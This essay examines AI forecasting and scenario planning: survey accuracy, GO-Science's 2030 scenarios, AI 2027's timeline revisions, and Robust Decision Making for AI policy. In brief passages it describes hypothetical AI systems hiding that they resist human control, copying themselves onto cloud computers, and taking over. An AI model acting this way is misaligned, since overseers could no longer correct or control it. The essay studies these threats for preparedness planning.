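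People who followed AI closely could forecast its progress much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a computer-use test (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). Some had argued that the cybersecurity test was hard instead of extending the trend. Their forecast for a test of fixing software was too high (88%, against 80.9%).

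These forecasters looked only a year ahead and knew the recent scores, so their success is less impressive than it sounds. Even so, they expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the total was nearly twice that, at $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only some of the error. The bolder forecasters might have tripled the correct figure, which would have given $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

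The choice of questions also matters. Benchmarks are popular because they give clear answers, but Epoch AI points out that their tasks are much tidier than real research, and a high score needn't mean that AI can do that research. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes in the debate about catastrophe. A forecaster could predict all of these correctly and still learn little about whether people will keep control of AI. Questions about what testers find when they look for dangerous behaviour would be more useful, though harder to write and score.

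The 421 forecasters underestimated what AI companies would earn and overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. Moving every date forward to correct for past mistakes would have improved the forecast of what companies would earn but made the forecast of public worry worse.

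## AI Scenarios 2030 and AI 2027: two ways of writing scenarios

Most forecasters who underestimated AI had to give a date, a score or a percentage. Scenario writers instead describe a possible future in enough detail for people to work out what they would do if it happened. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and civil servants, publishes sets of five AI futures without saying how likely any of them is. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, wrote a single story called AI 2027, with a date for almost every event.

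### Choosing five futures out of 32

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023, for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government took part in workshops and reviews. The team began with 27 factors that mattered to the future of AI and were hard to predict, such as whether AI would improve itself and how much global conflict there would be. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

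For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. On access, for example, one extreme had a few big companies controlling the models, and the other had many small developers whose models anyone could download and run.

The team then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties and discarded combinations that didn't fit together. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. For instance, the experts thought people were unlikely to trust unsafe systems. If the team had decided that unsafe AI could never be widely used, it would have discarded all eight combinations with both features. In the end, thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and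 interesting.

They weren't voting on which futures were most likely. The Centre for Future Generations also published five scenarios, in *The future of AI*, and chose them partly because they were thought-provoking. So a policy that works in four out of five scenarios doesn't therefore have an 80% chance of working.

GO-Science also left out any new action by the UK government, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require such action, so all five futures were difficult. When researchers showed the scenarios to members of the public, people found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

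### The five scenarios of June 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set. The team kept the method but added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. The team scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
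| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than that of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and people limit what they let AI do. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but freely available models nearly match the best ones, and attackers usually have the advantage over defenders.

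In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's job, humans still supervise it, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but employers use it to replace staff, and two American companies dominate the market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029 onward, and the leading system hides that it has learned to resist human control.

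The scores are rough. For example, GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in its list of changes since 2023.

The set also leaves out some important combinations. The only scenario with the highest capability has the lowest security, so officials can't use the set to ask what they would do if AI surpassed experts but stayed under control. One of the 2023 scenarios did combine very capable AI with fairly good safety, but GO-Science changed its safety score from 4 to 1 when it turned that scenario into Take-Off. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI could spread slowly because of laws, costs or habits, but none of the five scenarios describes this.

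### Stress-testing one policy

To stress-test a policy, officials imagine carrying it out in each scenario. They ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. They also look for changes that would help in several scenarios.

Suppose the health department plans to sign a ten-year contract with one American company for AI that reads hospital scans, and so to train fewer radiologists. The results below are invented but follow from GO-Science's descriptions.

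| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The AI still needs human checks, and there are too few radiologists to do them. |
| Open Frontier | Free models become nearly as good, so the hospitals overpay for years. Cyberattacks often interrupt the service. |
| Augmented Growth | The plan mostly works, but radiologists lose skills they need when the system fails. |
| Transformation Economy | The AI reads scans very well, but when the contract ends there is almost nobody else to buy from. |
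| Take-Off | The best systems reach Britain months late, and staff approve readings that they can't check. |

Training more radiologists and regularly practising without the AI would each help in at least three of these futures. A right to leave the contract early would save money in Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy, though, a long contract protects the hospitals from price rises, so the department would want that right for itself but not for the supplier.

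Officials would also choose something to watch, such as how far free models lag behind the best ones. They could then test the plan against a shock. One of GO-Science's examples is that safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every possible use.

The test doesn't show how much to spend on protection. A backup service that costs £20 million and would save £400 million, but only in Take-Off, is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance of happening. GO-Science leaves that judgement to the department. Analysts who run a plan through thousands of futures by computer can at least calculate such thresholds.

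The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what problems each might cause. Focusing on these three was reasonable given how fast AI was improving, but in the example above, one of the two dropped scenarios makes the strongest case for training radiologists.

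### Who has used them, and how they have aged

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies, and thirteen departments and agencies contributed to workshops for the new set. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) repeats the advice to departments but adds no evidence that it works. Neither source names a policy that officials changed because of the scenarios. The health department's case describes how staff adapted and checked the scenarios, but not what they decided afterwards. There is some evidence that officials use the scenarios, nearly all of it from the office that wrote them, but none that the scenarios have improved their policies.

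At least one of the 2023 scenarios is now out of date. In AI Disappoints, the big companies in 2030 were only just moving beyond advanced versions of 2023's chatbots and image generators. GO-Science replaced it with Slow Burn, explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks that AI could complete with about 50% success had risen from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

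Parts of the new set also went out of date within months. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI still struggles in 2030 to produce new insights, but by November 2026 real AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The limited adoption and modest job losses in Slow Burn are still possible, because they depend on employers and the public as well as on what AI can do.

### One story with dates

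The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. An article about the group, *AI Futures Project*, traces its method to "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 forecast by its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI.

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors first described events up to the middle of 2025, then wrote what they thought would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also collected comments from more than 100 readers and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies.

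In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, exists by the end of the year. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, companies and countries keep racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to keep control of AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

GO-Science's team mainly checked whether the features of each scenario were consistent with one another. Writers of a dated story also have to explain how each situation leads to the next, including who notices a problem and what they do about it. The drawback is that they have to choose one outcome wherever several are possible. When the AI 2027 team published their scenario, they thought 2027 was an especially likely year for the events in it, but some of their median dates were later.

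### The dates moved later, then much earlier

AI 2027 contains many dates and numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the story's first year with what had happened. On measures such as test scores, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

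At that pace, the events that AI 2027 sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 months, or December 2027. The same calculation turns the roughly 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 into about 49, or May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly than before, which would push the dates later unless AI sped up the research.

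The 65% figure also depends on how the authors averaged their results. They averaged within categories of prediction first, but averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%. By July 2026, further data had raised their preferred figure to about 75%.

The group also publishes forecasts based on a mathematical model of AI progress. These use three milestones:

- An **automated coder** is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.
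- A **superhuman AI researcher** is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI to help them.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually everything they do.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
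| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the first two forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how they estimated when the automated coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had relied on the length of tasks AI could complete, but nobody knew how long those tasks had to be before AI could replace a programmer.

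Their preferred new method is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

The large revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR thought 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of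 their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

They then made new forecasts in several ways. Simple extensions of recent trends gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That result relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and they couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong. The whole revision also depends heavily on one estimate about one company.

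Other people changed their forecast dates too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

If the November forecast is roughly right, GO-Science's set of scenarios is too narrow at the fast end. In Take-Off, its most extreme scenario, AI doesn't surpass experts until 2029. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance of this happening before 2028. An official who tested a policy against all five scenarios would still have missed a future that some well-informed forecasters expect.

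But nobody could safely have built a plan around Kokotajlo's central date either, because it moved. Late in 2025, he expected AI to replace programmers in 2029. Less than a year later, he expected it to replace the best researchers, which is harder, in 2027. Because AI 2027 gave dates, its authors could see when they were wrong. GO-Science's scenarios are much harder to refute, because GO-Science says the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another.

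### From prediction to recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long story, *AI 2040*, which its authors call "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They make AI research public so that each country can see what the other is doing, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The authors don't expect governments to adopt this plan, but they predict that if governments did, the effects would be roughly as described.

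GO-Science keeps government action out of its scenarios so that officials can test different policies against them. The AI Futures Project instead tests a single policy by building a whole scenario around it, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". Its members try to write a detailed and plausible account of the policy succeeding. If they can't, or if the account includes unpleasant side effects, the policy is weaker than it looked.

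For example, recommending that two countries limit their AI research is easy, but someone who writes a story about it has to decide how each would discover a secret data centre, what would happen if it found one, and why neither would leave the agreement after an election. *AI 2040* comes with separate papers on secret projects, on checking compliance and on what could make the deal fail.

This exercise is useful, but the authors are testing their own plan, and a good writer can make a bad plan succeed on paper. The exercise would be more convincing if opponents of the plan wrote a scenario in which it fails.

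A more immediate problem is that by November, the authors thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, two years before the treaty in their story. They now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Does detail make a story too convincing?

Adding details to a prediction can't make it more probable. The United States and China can't be more likely to sign a treaty in 2029 than to sign one at all. Yet people often find detailed predictions more believable.

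In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The first group gave an average of 0.14% and the second 0.47%, although an invasion of Poland is only one of many ways relations could have broken down. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

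AI 2027 contains hundreds of such details, so its exact course of events was always extremely unlikely, but that doesn't make its endings unlikely. If a hundred different stories each had a 0.3% chance and all ended with people losing control of AI, that outcome would have a 30% chance. A reader of AI 2027 sees only one such story and has to guess how many others end the same way.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that predicting the effects of its plan is immensely difficult, and compares the task to predicting how best to fight a third world war. It still considers the attempt worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to work through a war over Taiwan in great detail, because detail exposes problems that would not show up in a summary.

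That is a good reason to write detailed scenarios and for planners to work through them. But ordinary readers may remember a frightening account of 2027 and forget that some of its authors had later dates in mind. Printing a probability next to each of the main events would help.

### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Tetlock tested whether imagining scenarios makes experts better forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It). Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and many paths the Japanese economy might take. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

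Each outcome had become more vivid, and the experts raised its probability without lowering the others enough. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, an outcome they put at 30% should be about 19% once the total is scaled to 100%. But scaling would not have corrected all of the error, because the experts had also raised their estimates for things that didn't happen.

The experts who suffered most were specialists in the subject who drew on many ideas. In Tetlock's other work, people who think this way usually forecast better than those who apply one big theory to everything, but here their willingness to take odd possibilities seriously worked against them.

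The scenario module that Mellers and colleagues tested in the Good Judgment Project had a better result. It taught people to think of new futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made.

Among all first-season participants except the market traders, the test statistics imply that scenario training improved accuracy by about 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Probability training improved it by 0.14 standard deviations more than scenario training did. Scenario training seemed to help most in the first week a question was open, when people working alone scored 0.41 with it and 0.44 without it (lower is better). Midway through the time a question was open, both groups scored 0.40. The researchers dropped scenario training in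 the second season and kept probability training.

Scenarios may help people notice possibilities early on, but people then need to check the probabilities they assign. After a day discussing Take-Off, a department could list mutually exclusive outcomes, give each a probability, and make sure the total is 100%. It can't do this with GO-Science's five scenarios, because they overlap.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied decisions instead of forecasts. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. It also improved the quality of decisions more than the usual strategic planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the higher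 ratings may only show that they felt better about them.

Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students. One was Meissner and Wulf's. The other two tested whether scenarios make people more or less confident, and reached opposite conclusions. Another study found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster, but successful companies may just have more money to spend on planning.

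Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi later described their own tests with working executives in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*. The executives made strategic choices, took part in a scenario workshop, and then chose again. Their confidence didn't change, but their choices often changed a great deal, usually towards options that were more flexible or had more long-term value.

This is the most encouraging result for GO-Science, which hopes that officials will adapt their plans in the same way. But a more flexible choice isn't always better, since flexibility usually means giving something up, and the researchers couldn't wait decades to see how the investments turned out. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi also tested only the effect of using scenarios once, so their study doesn't show whether executives who practise regularly get better at long-term decisions.

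*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation, where researchers can see straight away whether a choice works. Players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who imagined several futures found it easier to switch because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. The game rewarded only players who switched, so it can't show whether scenarios would also persuade people to give up a strategy they ought to keep.

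## Robust Decision Making: choosing without agreed probabilities

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts use a computer to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. This can reveal conditions that would ruin a policy but that a set of five written scenarios might leave out. Analysts consider probabilities only late in the process, and sometimes not at all. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000, and RAND has since used it in planning for water, energy and coastal resilience.

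### The method step by step

An early climate study by David Robalino and Lempert (2000) shows how Robust Decision Making works. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), uses the study as its main illustration.

Analysts first frame the decision by listing the goals, the available strategies, the uncertainties, and the ways actions might lead to outcomes. For example, Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government with a carbon tax should also subsidise energy-saving technology. They compared a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together.

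They then ran the strategies through many simulated futures. In their model, a varied population of energy users made choices that affected the economy, which then affected their later choices. Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. For others, such as how strongly energy costs slow economic growth, they had only a plausible range. There were too many combinations to run them all, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 that could represent the rest. In each future they measured each strategy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best strategy for that future.

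Next, analysts look for the conditions under which each strategy fails. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and 160 of those failures come from the 250 runs in which energy stays cheap and new technology spreads slowly. These two conditions account for 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 64% of the runs that meet them. Analysts want both percentages to be high, and they want few enough conditions for officials to remember. The conditions form a kind of scenario, derived from the plan's weaknesses instead of from a workshop.

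Robalino and Lempert found that adding subsidies could work better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the technology became more economical as its use grew or people learned about it by adopting it.

Analysts can use probabilities when they compare the trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert mapped which strategy was better for different chances of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from textbook assumptions. Combining a tax with subsidies was better when both chances were moderate or large. A minister could use that map without choosing an exact probability for either.

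Finally, analysts revise the strategies and repeat the process. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a philosophical discussion of such methods, gives the example of flood planners who use early results to devise new arrangements of walls. Analysts also search the full range of futures for cases in which the strategy they were about to recommend fails. Lempert and colleagues continue until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy. The computer doesn't choose it for them; in 2006, Lempert and three co-authors described the output as "a small number of key trade-offs for decision-makers to ponder".

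### Three strategies for an uncertain decade

A government might have to choose between three AI strategies. It can act early by imposing strict rules, wait for more evidence, or build capacity by hiring testers and passing emergency powers it doesn't yet use. The table gives invented payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

| Strategy | AI progress slows | Progress continues | AI takes off | Largest regret |
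|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 40 (50) | 70 (0) | 80 (0) | 50 |
| Wait | 90 (0) | 50 (20) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| Build capacity | 75 (15) | 65 (5) | 60 (20) | 20 |

If AI takes off, acting early is worth 80 and waiting is worth nothing, so waiting has a regret of 80. Building capacity isn't the best strategy in any of the three futures, but it never falls more than 20 points short of the best. A government would choose it under the minimax regret rule, which picks the strategy with the smallest maximum regret.

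Now suppose two advisers insist on using probabilities. One gives an 80% chance that progress slows, 15% that it continues and 5% that AI takes off. Waiting then has an expected value of

0.8 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 79.5,

compared with 72.75 for building capacity and 46.5 for acting early. The other adviser gives chances of 10%, 30% and 60%. On those figures, acting early is worth 73, building capacity 63 and waiting 24.

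Neither adviser thinks building capacity is the best option, but both could accept it. The adviser who favours waiting would lose 6.75 points by building capacity and 33 by acting early. The adviser who favours early action would lose 10 points by building capacity and 49 by waiting.

They can also work out which probabilities would give building capacity the highest expected value. If continued progress and a take-off are equally likely, this holds when the chance of a slowdown is between about 26% and 71%. But if good evidence put the chance of a slowdown at 95%, the government should wait.

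Analysts can also use the table to improve the strategy. Building capacity has its largest regret, 20 points, if AI takes off. Suppose officials draft emergency rules in advance, which lowers the payoff by one point in every future but adds ten if AI takes off. The payoffs become 74, 64 and 69, and the largest regret falls to 16. It now occurs if progress slows, so the next revision should raise the strategy's payoff in a slowdown.

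### Do the probabilities come back in unnoticed?

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that RDM avoids probabilities as completely as it seems to. They examine robust satisficing, the rule of choosing a strategy that meets a given standard across the widest range of futures.

With a standard of 70, acting early passes in two of the example's three futures, while waiting and building capacity each pass in only one. Suppose an analyst divides the slowdown into three near-copies, in which progress slows because chips run short, because investors lose interest, or because researchers run out of ideas. Each strategy's payoff is about the same in all three. Acting early then passes in two futures out of five, and the other two strategies each pass in three.

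The ranking has changed only because the analyst described a slowdown in more detail. Counting futures has the same effect as treating them as equally likely, so the added detail raised the weight of a slowdown from a third to three-fifths.

Running thousands of simulations doesn't remove the problem. Suppose experts agree only that some measure of AI capability will double every 3 to 24 months. If analysts spread their runs evenly over the doubling time, capability will double less than once a year in 57% of the runs. If they spread them evenly over the number of doublings per year, from 0.5 to 4, that share falls to 14%. A strategy that fails under rapid progress will therefore seem much more robust with the first set of runs, even though both choices look neutral.

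Analysts could instead test strategies against many sets of probabilities. Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in 1966, and Lempert has cited it as an inspiration for robust satisficing. Starr's rule is to choose the strategy that has the highest expected value for the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities. In the example, building capacity has the highest expected value for 46% of these sets, acting early for 44% and waiting for 10%.

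But these percentages give every set of probabilities equal weight, and the statistician Leonard Savage objected to putting probabilities on probabilities. If the government thinks each of its two advisers has a 50% chance of being right, it is in effect using a single forecast of 45%, 22.5% and 32.5%. It is then still maximising expected value, and on that forecast building capacity has the highest, at 67.9.

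Mogensen and Thorstad reply that when evidence is poor, the right attitude may be to hold many sets of probabilities, with no single set being correct. Measuring what share of these sets supports a strategy then isn't a guess about which set is true, just as counting a committee's votes isn't a guess about which member is right.

They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also doesn't work when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

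A more practical answer is to use tests that don't involve counting futures. With a standard of 60 instead of 70, building capacity passes in every future, so dividing them more finely doesn't change the result. Adding copies of a future doesn't change a strategy's largest regret either. Both tests still depend on which futures are on the list, so adding one in which thieves steal dangerous models from the government's own testers may change the answer.

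### Why settle for good enough?

Even if robustness is a sensible aim, it isn't obvious why a strategy should only have to be good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking at options one at a time and taking the first that meets a set standard, which saves the effort of looking at the rest. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this saved effort doesn't justify satisficing in RDM, where the strategies are already being compared with each other.

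One defence is that trying to get the best outcome may be "self-deceptive" when nobody knows the probabilities, as Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue in *What Makes A Good Decision?* They recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that would produce it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad add an argument from voting theory, which treats each possible set of probabilities as a voter. Starr's rule is like an election in which each voter picks one favourite, and building capacity beats acting early by 46% to 44%. If the government instead considers two slightly different versions of building capacity, they split the vote and get about 23% each. Acting early then wins, although no voter's opinion of it has changed.

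If voters can approve as many strategies as they like, similar strategies don't take votes from each other. Suppose each voter approves every strategy with an expected value of at least 60. Building capacity is worth at least 60 in all three futures, so every voter approves it, while two-thirds approve acting early. Adding a second version of building capacity would not change either total.

This argument favours a fixed standard over regret, the measure RDM analysts normally use. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme worth 10 if progress slows, 30 if it continues and 150 if AI takes off. The best payoff in a take-off is then 150, so the largest regret of building capacity rises from 20 to 90. The largest regret of acting early rises only to 70, and that of the crash programme is 80. Under minimax regret, the government therefore chooses to act early because of a proposal it rejects.

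Lempert and his co-authors defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that an irrelevant proposal shouldn't decide the result. They add that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable whatever anyone did, no strategy would have any regret, even though the outcome would be catastrophic. The same would be true if people lost control of AI under every policy on the list.

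A weakness of a fixed standard is that someone has to choose it, and the choice can change which option does best. In the example, building capacity passes in the most futures if the standard is 60, but acting early does if it is 70. A government that can't agree on probabilities may not agree on a standard either. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that there may be better voting methods that need no standard, and they leave open whether robust satisficing is the right rule.

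Robust Decision Making does not yet have a long record of success. It is only about 25 years old, and people use it for decisions whose effects will take decades to appear.

### The fishery experiment

Researchers can at least test whether this kind of help changes people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing economic and environmental goals under great uncertainty.

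Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, later explained the design in a talk that Maven's Notebook reported in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned people to a computer display that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios without probabilities or as forecasts with them. Participants explored the options and then chose a policy. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of those 18 were also robust. Someone who picked at random from the 18 would therefore choose a robust policy about 28% of the time.

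Both groups explored the options in much the same way, and equal numbers found policies with a high expected value. But people who saw scenarios chose the robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Having the probabilities didn't seem to help people who saw forecasts, and they were more likely to agree that they tended to imagine a single future and plan for it.

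This is good evidence that how analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose. It doesn't show that the robust choices were better, because that depends on how much someone should give up to avoid the worst case. Parker himself warns that scenarios can make unlikely futures seem as likely as the others.

The researchers originally expected scenarios to help people design new options, according to Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the original project. Participants would start with a list that lacked the best strategy and would succeed if they discovered it. But in the published experiment, the display affected people's choices and made little difference to how they explored. Revising strategies is central to RDM, and the experiment gives little reason to think that scenarios make people better at it.

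The participants also had a working model of the fishery to explore. Analysts who want to use RDM for AI first have to build a model.

### Preparing for AI crises without ranking them

One way around this problem is to keep testing across many futures but use human judgement instead of a simulation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does this for government responses to AI emergencies. It applies capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners have long used to work out what a state must be able to do in many different crises.

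Governments more often rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. Serious AI risks could easily fall outside those limits.

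Finding out what a government could do in a crisis is easier than estimating how likely the crisis is. For example, officials can ask today who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down.

Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they used three either-or distinctions, such as whether the harm was intended, which gives eight combinations. They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems already in use.

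Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might favor capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while another might count only those that would stop a crisis outright.

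So far the researchers have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they regard the results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

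If the agreement between rules holds up, governments could start some preparations before deciding how cautious to be. But part of the agreement results from the method, because every rule counts only capabilities that raters consider at least moderately effective.

The method also faces Mogensen and Thorstad's problem. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes, so the choice of scenarios determines the ranking. US emergency planners once based a list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this by declaring in advance how they distinguish scenarios and including a scenario for every combination of those distinctions. That makes the choice of scenarios easier to criticise, but the scores still depend on which distinctions they chose. When several scenarios fitted the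 same combination, the researchers also preferred the more severe ones, which favours capabilities for extreme events.

They checked their scenarios against GO-Science's five futures for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the five, though most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that expects slow progress might therefore doubt that it needs the whole list.

### The missing simulation

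*Capability-Based Planning* shows that a small team can compare futures by hand, but its raters have to judge how each crisis would unfold. A simulation could reveal effects they didn't expect, such as companies moving their research abroad in response to a new rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and recommends testing regulations on simulated companies and users before adopting them. These tests would be meant to find side effects rather than predict the future.

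Several people have proposed building such models. Jonas, Echo and colleagues describe plans for a "policy simulation sandbox" in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*. Free software for exploring thousands of futures already exists, so programming isn't the main obstacle, but nobody seems to have produced a model of AI governance that officials trust enough to put through the full RDM cycle.

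The main difficulty is knowing which rules to put in the model. Flood planners understand how water moves and have records of past storms. A model of AI policy would need rules for how companies respond to regulation, how quickly AI speeds up its own development, and when a safeguard stops working. Experts disagree about all three, and there is little data to settle the disagreements.

Working simulations of AI progress exist, but their record isn't reassuring. The AI Futures Project built its model to forecast dates, not to compare policies. The recent speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely under that model, so anyone who had tested policies on it would have given little weight to such a speed-up.

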